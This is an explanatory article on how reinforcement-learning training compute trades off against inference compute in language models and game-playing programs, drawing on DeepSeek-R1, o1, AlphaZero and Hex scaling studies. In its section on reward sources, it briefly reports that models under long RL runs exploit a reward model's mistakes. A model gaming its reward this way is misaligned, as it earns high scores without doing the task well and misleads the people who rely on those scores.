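# The exchange rate between reinforcement learning training compute and inference-time compute

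## What is being exchanged, and how the rate is measured

A large language model can give better answers if its developers use more computation to train it before release, or if its users let it compute for longer on each question. Since 2024, a growing part of training has been reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and is updated based on its scores. The exchange rate between RL training compute and inference compute (the computation spent on answering) is the amount of one that can replace a given amount of the other at equal performance. Companies care about this rate because they pay for training once but for inference on every question. Forecasters care because a released model may still become more capable when given more compute per question.

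The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines training compute as the total number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) in a training run. Inference compute is measured in the same unit.

### One model, two budgets

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, applied RL to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and tracked its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. The share of the model's individual answers that were correct rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run, which produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The researchers then had the finished model answer each question several times and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy to 86.7%. This further gain of about nine points required no additional training, but it took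 several times the computation on every question.

The model's answers grew steadily longer during RL, so the trained model also used more inference compute per answer than the model it started from. Late in the run, the researchers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and accuracy and length jumped together. The rise in accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9% therefore reflects increases in both training and inference compute. Measuring the exchange rate cleanly requires varying one while holding the other fixed.

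Pre-training comes before RL and produces the base model, which learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's case. RL then trains the model on its own answers. Guo and colleagues used a policy gradient method in which the model writes 16 answers to a question and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If no answer in the group is correct, the rewards are all the same and give the update no direction.

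The whole run took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Much of the compute counted as RL training is therefore spent generating answers, as it is in inference. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) splits the RL budget into generating answers, scoring them and updating the model.

Rewards come from either a program or a reward model. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the result by comparing the final number with the known one or by running the code on test cases. No such check exists for a helpful letter or a good summary, so people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Guo and colleagues also trained a reward model for helpfulness, but had another language model judge the pairs. They did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks, because during long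 RL runs the model being trained tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is a longer chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Another is best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one chosen by a selector, which may be a test, a proof checker, a learned scorer or a person. Game-playing programs use tree search. They explore possible moves and the replies to them, search the promising lines further, and use more compute by growing a larger tree.

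How much repeated sampling helps depends heavily on how the final answer is selected. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, o1 solved 74% of AIME problems with one answer each, 83% with a majority vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scorer ranked 1,000. No method of selecting from k answers can do better than pass@k, the chance that at least one of them is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary single-answer accuracy. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, its pass@10 on that question is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

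### Reading a chart with a logarithmic axis

Most of the evidence on both budgets comes as charts with the score on the vertical axis and compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by ten. A straight line means a constant gain per tenfold increase. If that gain is 15 points, starting from 1 unit of compute, the first 15 points take 9 extra units, the next 15 take 90, and the 15 after that take 900. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that readers easily mistake such a line for healthy, steady progress when the compute required is rising exponentially. The o1 announcement contained two charts of this type, one for RL and one for thinking time.

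The line also has to bend, because no score can exceed 100%. Over a wide enough range the curve is S-shaped, and it looks straight between scores of roughly 20% and 80%.

A better system's curve on the same chart may be further left or steeper. A curve half a power of ten further left reaches every score with about a third of the compute. A steeper curve is worth more because the saving grows with the compute budget. Forethought's example is alpha-beta pruning, a technique for skipping useless branches in game search, which halves the exponent of the compute needed and so doubles the slope. If ten times more training compute shifts a model's inference curve left without changing its shape, the length of that shift, in powers of ten, is the exchange rate.

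### The exchange rate r

Write T for training compute and I for inference compute per question. Where both curves are straight,

score = a · log10(T) + b · log10(I) + constant

Here a is the number of points gained from ten times more training, and b the number gained from ten times more inference. Ten times more training lifts the score by a. To come back down to the old score, inference has to shrink by a/b orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). So

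r = a / b

and ten times more training replaces 10^r times more inference.

Suppose a = 15, b = 30 and the constant is 20, with both budgets expressed as multiples of some reference amount. Training of 10 and inference of 10 give a score of 20 + 15 + 30 = 65. The score is also 65 with training of 1 and inference of about 32, training of 100 and inference of about 3.2, or training of 1,000 and inference of 1. On a chart with training on the horizontal axis and inference on the vertical axis, both logarithmic, these four points lie on a straight line, which is the equal-performance curve for a score of 65. Inference falls by half a power of ten along this line for each tenfold increase in training. The curve for a score of 80 is parallel and half a power of ten higher, and the exchange rate is 0.5 everywhere on the chart.

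These numbers are close to an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who concludes from OpenAI's charts in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that ten times more RL is worth about three times more inference, an r of roughly 0.5. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the data behind this estimate as thin. Ord usually gives the inverse, 1/r, saying that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found an r of about 1.2 for the board game Hex, but the training compute there covers everything the program learned, since it had no pre-training.

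The rate r is still a/b if the score is an S-shaped function of the same sum, because two budgets with equal sums still have equal scores. But when a and b are read off different charts, both slopes need to come from the same range of scores. Otherwise, the flattening near the top of one curve distorts the measured rate.

A more serious problem is that RL may change b. Training that enables a model to make good use of a longer chain of thought steepens its inference curve, which makes r vary from one point of the chart to the next. The rate also depends on how the inference compute is used. For o1, replacing a single answer with a vote among 64 takes 1.8 orders of magnitude more inference compute and raised the score by 9 points, or 5 points per order of magnitude. Ord finds around 30 points per order of magnitude for longer thinking on the same competition. The vote started from 74%, where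 the S-curve is already flattening, and this explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. A value of r is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task, the range of scores and the method of inference.

### The sample exchange rate N*

The formula has no place for a model with no RL at all, since the logarithm of zero does not exist. To compare a base model with its RL-trained successor, Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, counts samples instead:

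N* = the smallest N for which A(N) ≥ a_RL

A(N) is the accuracy of best-of-N from the base model with a given selector, a_RL is the accuracy of one answer from the trained model, and N* is the smallest N for which A(N) is at least a_RL. For example, a base model might get a question right 10% of the time and the trained model 78% of the time. If the selector never errs, A(N) is the probability that at least one of the N base answers is correct. This is 77.1% for 14 answers and 79.4% for 15, so N* is 15.

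The rate is harder to measure on a whole benchmark, because some of the questions are ones the base model almost never answers correctly. If the trained model solves enough of them, the base model can't match its score at any practical N. N* depends just as much on the selector. In Bhatnagar's experiment with image generators, N* was about 8 with a perfect selector and above 32 with every selector that could be used in practice.

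N* and r measure different things. An N* of 15 means that 1.2 orders of magnitude of sampling replace an entire RL run, however much compute the run used. Calculating r requires a second run of a different size. If a run ten times larger raised N* from 15 to 47, the extra order of magnitude of RL would replace half an order of magnitude of inference, and r would be 0.5. This holds only if the trained models' answers stay the same length. N* counts answers, so if the trained model writes five times as much per answer as the base model, fifteen base answers use only three times as much compute as one trained answer.

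### Confusions that recur

**RL compute and total training compute.** A tenfold increase in RL compute rarely increases total training compute tenfold. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 101,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for the RL run that produced R1-Zero, while the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 2,664,000 for pre-training the base model. Ten times as much RL would have multiplied the sum of the two by only 1.3. Ord points out that once RL compute has grown as large as pre-training compute, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5.

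Some models are already past that point. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the compute for that coding model went into additional training and RL on top of another company's open model. That share is not all RL, but multiplying it by ten would multiply the total by almost nine. For small experimental models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts the best share for RL at about 20% of training compute at 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 28% at 680 million. A value of r for RL compute does not directly give r for pre-training or total compute.

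**Tokens and operations.** Many charts show tokens on the inference axis because tokens are easy to count, but the number of operations per token depends on the size of the model. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token and generating text takes about 2. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) and *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) both use this rule. By this estimate, generating a 10,000-token answer takes 1.4 × 10^15 operations with a 70-billion-parameter model and a tenth as many with a 7-billion-parameter model.

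The rate also depends on whether cost is measured in tokens or money. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models at about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The older model, o4-mini, needed about 43 million tokens and GPT-5.2 about 5 million, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. GPU-hours also measure computation imperfectly. In its estimates of training costs, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5–20% in RL, so DeepSeek's GPU-hours probably overstate RL's share of the model's training computation.

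In the formula for r, T is a one-time cost to the developer, while I is a cost incurred with every question. The number of questions a model answers doesn't change r, but it does affect whether extra training or extra inference is cheaper. Ord considers a company whose tenfold increase in RL adds about a tenth to its total training bill and does as much good as tripling the reasoning tokens in every answer. The extra training is cheaper for a model with millions of users, but tripling the tokens is far cheaper for a laboratory that wants one hard problem solved. The break-even volume is the number of questions after which the extra training has paid for itself. Calculating it requires accounting for changes in inference prices. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year.

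## Why training and inference can replace each other

Jones expected much less compute to be needed at test time than in training, and was surprised that test-time compute and training compute could so easily substitute for each other in Hex. Jones later explained this by suggesting that a search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position that might arise. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) also distinguishes search, which plans from a single position and learns nothing that carries over to others, from a neural network, which generalises.

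The amount of training needed to replace a given amount of search therefore depends on how much the cases have in common. If every Hex position were an unrelated puzzle, training would have to solve each one separately and would save no search until that position came up again. If a few patterns cover most positions, solving a small sample of positions is enough. Jones's explanation accounts for the size of training budgets relative to the budget for a single move, but it doesn't predict an exchange rate.

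Jones also describes a toy model, credited to Paul Christiano, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice the opponent's compute draws two thirds of all the numbers and so wins two thirds of the games, which is close to the result in Hex. Jones says the match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, a player uses compute to generate a pool of candidate strategies and plays the best one, much as best-of-N does with answers.

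### Search as a teacher

Training can replace some search because a search finds better moves than the network proposes by itself, and the network can then train on those moves. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.

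In every position of a game, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates the position, and the program adds this value to the running average of every move on the path. The strongest moves end up with the most visits, and the program chooses its move with probabilities based on the visit counts. Once the game is over, training adjusts the network to reduce

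loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's actual result and v is the network's estimate of it. The search gives move a the probability π(a), while the network alone gives it p(a). The last term keeps the weights θ small. Training moves the network's first guess towards what the search found after 1,600 simulations. The next games use the updated network, whose better guesses also make the search stronger. DeepMind (2017) described the gain from each round as small, but three days and 4.9 million games were enough for superhuman play.

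*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the loop to chess and shogi and called the program AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero had adopted a new network only if it won 55% of its games against the old one, while AlphaZero updates a single network continually. It used 5,000 chips to play the games and 64 newer chips to train the network. Most of its training compute therefore went to search, which is also what the finished program uses inference compute for when it plays.

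A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, shows how much of the search's strength ends up in the network's weights. With search, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Without search, the network played its most probable move and reached 3,055, so it would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Yet this was almost the rating of AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics chips. Training had nearly replaced the older program's entire search, and adding search to the new network still raised its rating by more than 2,000 points.

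Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same method for Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, and called it expert iteration. The tree search is the expert and the network is the apprentice. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, and the expert searches for a good move in each. A new apprentice learns to imitate those moves, then guides the expert's searches in the next round. A round can raise the apprentice at most to the expert's level, and the improvement is smaller if the apprentice imitates the expert imperfectly.

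One experiment gives a rough estimate of the exchange rate. The expert was a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move with no network to guide it. After training on the expert's choices in 400,000 positions, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the expert without searching. Producing the training examples took at least 400,000 searches, so the apprentice has to play at least that many moves before it saves as much compute as its training used.

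Anthony and colleagues then used the apprentice network to guide the search, and the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain search. The network made the search take twice as long, but giving the plain search twice as many simulations led to a win rate of only 56%. Training had replaced some search and also made each unit of search far more productive.

In these games the rules decide who has won. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar loop for questions that have no such check, called iterated amplification or iterated distillation and amplification. A person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the answers. A second model learns to predict the person's decisions, so it can take the person's place and produce many more examples. The main model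 then learns to give the combined answer directly, and in the next round its copies can handle harder subquestions.

In the ideal case, the reductions in inference compute multiply with each round of training. If every question splits into three subquestions, five levels deep, the bottom level has 243 subquestions. If each round taught the model to answer directly what had previously required one level of splitting, then after five rounds it would answer the original question in one step.

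Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a fixed program in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as one given the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the model given correct answers needed tens of millions of answers. The experiments did not test whether people can split up real questions in this way.

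RL for language models usually has no search tree, but the principle is the same. DeepSeek's 16 answers to each question amount to a small search. The checker identifies the good answers, and the update makes the model more likely to give one of them on the first attempt.

### RL as reweighting

Many RL methods for language models add a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, one draws answers from the new model and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the new model than under the old one. Training then maximises

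average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the new model, π₀ is the base model and β is the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible π in a few lines. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. Setting the derivative for each answer y to zero, with a constant λ to make the probabilities sum to 1, gives

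R(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where R(y) is the reward and Z rescales the total to 1. The ideal result of RL is therefore the base model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the base model as a prior belief about which answer to give, which the reward updates as evidence would. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which includes a proof of the same equivalence, simulates RL for agents whose weights are inaccessible.

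If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). A base model that is right 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. With β = 0.5, the odds grow 7.4-fold and accuracy rises to 45%. With β = 0.25, they grow 55-fold and accuracy rises to 86%. The correct answers keep their relative probabilities, so one that was twice as probable as another before RL still is afterwards.

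Best-of-N reweights the base model too. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the factor by which it multiplies an answer's probability as

N · F^(N−1)

where F is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher. For N = 16, an answer at the very top becomes 16 times as probable and one at the 90th percentile 3.3 times, while a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less probable. No answer can gain more than a factor of N.

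The two kinds of reweighting have different formulas but nearly the same effect. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of text, that they converge as answers get longer if N grows as e raised to the KL divergence. Matching an ideally trained model at a divergence of 7 then takes about 1,100 samples, and each further 2.3 units of divergence multiplies that number by ten. If a tenfold increase in RL compute moved the model 1.15 units further from the base, r would be 0.5. The theorem doesn't cover how fast actual training moves the model, so r must be measured experimentally.

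Some researchers argue that RL mostly sharpens the base model, making its probable answers more probable whether or not they are correct. If so, inference methods could do the same without any reward. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared this kind of sharpening with RL that rewards correct answers. On easier mathematics problems with 3-billion-parameter models, sharpening at inference was sometimes competitive. On three sets of competition problems with a stronger 4-billion-parameter model, it did worse than ordinary sampling, and RL with a reward for correctness did best.

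Using RL to train a model towards its own most probable answers was also unstable. One such model ended at 19.6% on the MATH-500 problem set, against 66.9% for the version rewarded for correct answers. Mittal and colleagues attribute the collapse to short answers, which tend to be more probable because they contain fewer tokens. Inference therefore can't reliably replace RL that rewards correct answers unless something, such as a checker, supplies information about which answers are correct.

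### How many samples match a trained model

Suppose a base model answers a question correctly with probability p and the selector is perfect. All N samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. To reach an accuracy of q, N has to satisfy

1 − (1 − p)^N = q

Moving the 1 across and taking logarithms gives

N = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.41 and q = 0.68, this is 2.16, so about two samples from the base model would match one from the trained model.

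That result holds only if every problem is equally hard. A benchmark average of 41% could also come from a base model that solves half the problems with probability 0.80 and the other half with probability 0.02. Accuracy is then the average over both halves:

A(N) = 1 − ½ · (0.20^N + 0.98^N)

Reaching 68% now takes about 22 samples, ten times as many. The extra samples are nearly useless on the easy half, which is close to 100% after three attempts, and they help only slowly on the hard half.

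| Samples | Every problem at p = 0.41 | Half at 0.80, half at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 65% | 50% |
| 5 | 93% | 55% |
| 10 | 99% | 59% |
| 22 | 100% | 68% |

If the hard half had p = 0.001, about 446 samples would be necessary. At p = 0, accuracy would never rise above 50%.

Putting the average accuracy into the formula overestimates pass@k whenever difficulty varies. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* points out that pass@k is a concave function of single-answer accuracy, p. For a fixed number of samples, a rise in p adds less the higher p already is. The paper's scaling laws instead describe the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1. With parameters 0.41 and 0.59, which give a mean of 0.41 and put many problems near 0 and 1, reaching a pass@k of 68% takes six samples. Two benchmarks with identical average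 scores before and after RL can therefore have very different values of N*.

### Answers the base model never gives

Both reweighting formulas multiply the base model's probability, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses the term "coverage" for the corresponding requirement that the base model put enough probability on high-reward answers. A language model rarely gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a probability of one in a trillion is just as useless in practice.

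Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved how much training RL needs on such questions under simplified conditions. Training changes only the network's final layer, which scores the possible next tokens. Each question has exactly one correct answer, a sequence of L tokens from a vocabulary of k. Some setting of the final layer scores the correct next token above every alternative by a margin of at least γ whenever the preceding tokens are correct. The reward is 1 if the whole sequence is correct and 0 otherwise.

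On questions where the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, a policy gradient method can raise that probability to 1 − ε with about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward checks, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Repeated sampling depends on α in the same way, since the model needs 1/α attempts on average to produce one correct answer. The difference is that sampling incurs this cost again on every question, while RL incurs it during training and learns weights that work for new questions of the same kind. This is a precise version of Jones's explanation, with the margin γ determining how easily the learning carries over.

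Lowering the error rate over all questions can take many more reward checks. For a target error rate of 5%, the number depends on the base model's chance of success on the question 5% of the way through a ranking from hardest to easiest for that model. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this chance the likelihood quantile. The number of checks scales with its inverse, so a chance of one in 1,000 gives a factor of 1,000. If the base model does no better on that question than random guessing, the factor is k^L, where k is the vocabulary size and L is the answer length in tokens. For 20-token answers from a vocabulary of ten, that is 10^20.

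Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that, in the worst case, every method that learns only from the base model and the final outcome needs about as many checks. More pre-training raises the likelihood quantile, but by the time it has done so for a given error rate, the base model has nearly reached that error rate without RL.

A process reward does help, because it checks the answer after every token. The learner can then find the correct tokens one at a time, so the worst-case number of attempts scales with L · k, or 200 in the example. Tree search benefits similarly from evaluating partial solutions.

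In a synthetic test with answers of 128 tokens, the base model's probability of a correct answer was below 10^-12 for 4 of 32 types of question. RL with outcome rewards made no progress on these four over 4,000 steps of 1,024 answers each, while RL with process rewards raised the probability of a correct answer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also drew 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and from its base version. The post-trained model did better on most problems, but both scored zero on the hardest ones. This is weaker evidence, because 64 answers are too few to distinguish a probability of zero from one in 1,000.

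Some of the theorem's assumptions also don't hold for real language models. RL normally changes all the layers, so the features can improve during training. A mathematics problem has a huge number of valid chains of thought that end in the right answer, and their combined probability is far above k^-L. The lower bounds also describe the worst case. When practice on easier problems raises the chance of solving harder ones, RL can teach a model to solve problems it had almost no chance of solving at the start. The theorem is best read as a warning that outcome rewards and repeated sampling tend to fail on the same questions, so more of one may not make up for a shortage of the other.

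### Information learned per operation

Even when the base model finds correct answers, it may learn little from each one during RL. Ord argues this in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) by counting bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. In pre-training, the model sees the correct next token after every prediction. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. But a partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of the run.

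In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes a whole answer and then learns at most one bit. It gets the full bit only if it succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10% the result carries 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08. With answers of 10,000 tokens, RL yields less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long software tasks like those the organisation METR uses to evaluate AI models, Ord guesses that each attempt produces a million tokens, which would make RL about a million times less informative than pre-training for the same computation. In his essay on RL scaling, Ord connects this low information yield with the large increases in RL compute that further gains seem to require.

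Ord himself objects that the figures are only upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model does not necessarily learn more from a method with a higher limit. A reward for partial success can carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Bits also differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board rarely is.

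Evidence from RL strongly supports this last objection. DeepSeek's run supplied at most one bit about correctness for each of its 5.3 million answers, or less than a megabyte in all, yet accuracy on AIME rose by more than 60 points. Reweighting explains how so little information can raise accuracy this much, because picking one of 1,000 approaches the base model already knows takes only ten bits, while learning those approaches from scratch takes far more. AlphaZero's loop avoids this limit by getting more information from each game, as its search supplies a full set of move probabilities for every position in addition to the game's result.

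The argument also applies more to RL versus pre-training than to RL versus inference. Like RL, a pass-or-fail selector that checks 10,000-token answers after release gets at most one bit per answer. Longer tasks therefore increase the compute needed for both repeated sampling and RL, and the ratio between them does not necessarily change.

Ord hypothesizes that RL succeeds by producing depth in the areas it trains on, with little breadth beyond them. DeepMind's early game-playing systems were superhuman at the game they had practised, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose, so progress on one benchmark used to come with progress elsewhere. Ord expects this to become less true as RL grows. If he is right, an exchange rate measured on competition mathematics will overstate how much inference the same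 RL replaces in subjects that the training left out.

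## Experiments with board games

Board games make both training and inference compute easy to control, because an AlphaZero-style program is trained entirely through RL and the experimenter can choose how much it searches during play. Most of the experiments below still vary just one of the two. Only Jones's study of Hex varied both and reported how much of one replaces the other.

### The trade-off in Hex

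In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same for any board size, so Jones could make the game harder in small steps by enlarging the board from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The training took about 500 GPU-hours in total.

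Snapshots played each other in matches of 1,024 games, each playing black in half of them, and Jones turned the results into Elo ratings. Because Elo measures only differences between players, Jones fixed the scale by setting perfect play to zero, using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. The best snapshots matched MoHex's rating.

Each move used a search tree of 64 nodes (positions), both during training and for the main ratings. Jones took the highest-rated snapshot at each level of training compute and found that the rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The same slope fitted every board size, although each step up in size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

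Jones then varied the search. Snapshots from the 9×9 board played with trees of between 1 and 512 nodes, and for each rating Jones looked for the smallest combinations of training and test-time compute that reached it. On logarithmic axes these combinations lay on roughly straight lines. Each tenfold increase in training removed the need for about 15-fold test-time compute, so

r = log10(15) = 1.18

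Suppose a program needs a 512-node search to reach a certain rating. If the network stays the same size, the compute per move is proportional to the number of nodes. With ten times the training, the program needs 34 nodes for the same rating, and with a hundred times the training it needs about 2. At about 200 times, it needs only one node, so the network evaluates just the current position. The equal-performance curve ends there because there is no search left to remove. Further training could reduce inference compute only by enabling a smaller network to reach the same rating.

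Although r is above 1, training uses far more compute in absolute terms than searching for a move. Jones's largest 9×9 runs used about 10^17 operations, and a network that can learn perfect play on that board uses about 500,000 operations per position. Increasing training from 10^16 to 10^17 operations adds 9 × 10^16 operations. Shrinking a 64-node search 15-fold saves about 30 million operations per move, so it takes about three billion moves to save as much compute as the extra training used.

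Dividing the 500 points by 1.18 suggests that ten times more search is worth about 420 points. This estimate is approximate because the best snapshots at higher training budgets tend to have larger networks, which also use more compute per node. Some of the 500 points therefore come from extra inference-time compute.

The straight lines also fit only the middle of the range. A snapshot's rating follows an S-curve as its search grows, and the best rating for a given amount of training flattens near random play and near perfect play.

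Jones's setup needed unusually little computation. The network that mastered the 9×9 board had about 500,000 parameters, compared with about 20 million for ELF OpenGo, an open-source Go program, and used about 4,000 times less computation per position. Jones also used a modified tree search that needs far fewer nodes than the standard one, so each node probably improves play more than in other AlphaZero programs. Every network started from random weights, so the rate of 1.18 applies to the whole of training.

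### Returns to training in other games

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) repeated the training half of Jones's experiment on two other games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. Neumann and Gros rated 1,326 AlphaZero agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago, all with 300 search steps per move.

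They describe each player by a strength γ, defined so that player 1 beats player 2 with probability

γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂)

A player's Elo rating is 400 · log10(γ), where γ is their strength. If the rating rises linearly with log10(C), where C is compute, then γ is proportional to C^α, and α is the slope divided by 400. We can compare this exponent with the one in Christiano's random-number model from the previous section, where α is 1 because the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two players' compute.

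| | α | Elo per tenfold training compute | Wins with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number model | 1 | 400 | 67% |
| Hex | about 1.3 | about 500 | about 70% |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |

The slope for Hex is somewhat steeper than in the random-number model, and the difference grew when Jones rated every snapshot by its games against a single top player, which gave a slope of about 600. The slopes for Connect Four and Pentago are much flatter. The idea that a player's compute only sets the size of its pool of strategies therefore seems to describe Hex roughly and the other two games poorly.

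Calculating an exchange rate also requires the slope for search. If ten times more search added 420 points in Connect Four, roughly as it does in Hex, r would be about 0.5 instead of 1.18. But the lower training slope may come from the experimental setup rather than the game. Neumann and Gros varied only the width of their networks and kept the depth constant, while Jones varied both. Neumann and Gros also left most training settings at their defaults, and they expect that tuning could change the exponents. They offer no firm explanation for the gap.

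In an appendix, Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four agents of different sizes the same inference compute per move. Larger networks use more operations per position, so the largest ran up to a hundred times fewer search steps than the smallest. Larger networks still won, but only up to a certain size, which increased with the compute budget per move. The experiment shows how to divide inference compute between a larger network and a longer search. It gives no value for r, because more training would not have improved any of the agents.

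The best network for a training budget may be a poor choice for inference. On Neumann and Gros's curves, the best use of training compute is to train a large network and stop long before it has finished improving. If the same law held for Go and chess, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have reached higher ratings in the same training time with networks up to a hundred times larger, but these networks would have needed more computation to evaluate each position during play.

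A later study, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), helps to explain what search can still contribute after training. Neumann and Gros counted how often each position occurred in AlphaZero's games. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, in which the hundredth most common item appears roughly a hundredth as often as the most common one. The networks predicted the winner more accurately in common positions than in rare ones.

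The common positions were also the hardest to search. Most of them come early in a game, when very many continuations are still possible, and the time a conventional Connect Four solver needed fell exponentially as positions became rarer. Training thus worked best on the positions that take the most computation to search, and the larger errors remained in positions that can be searched quickly. This may be one reason why even a short search improves a trained network so much. The study used 300 search steps throughout, so it did not test this idea directly.

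In two other games, Oware and checkers, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Players remove pieces from the board in both games, so many games end in the same few positions, which become some of the most common in the training data. In Oware, Neumann and Gros found that the largest networks became more accurate in these simple endings and less accurate in openings, which matter more. In this range, using more training compute for a larger network lowers the rating, so the slope a is negative and a player would need more search to make up for the extra training.

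### Returns to search

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) measured how search affects a trained network's playing strength. Braun trained a chess network with 6.3 million parameters for two and a half days on eight graphics cards, which cost $43 to rent. The finished network then played the chess engine Stockfish 13 with different amounts of search.

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
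|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first of these tenfold increases was worth 3.4 times as much as the last. If the gain from training were the same throughout, r would be 3.4 times as high for the deepest searches in the table as for the shallowest. Some of the decline in the gain from search may come from how the program ran the deepest searches. It explored 16 lines at once to keep the graphics card busy, so it had to choose each line without knowing the results of the others.

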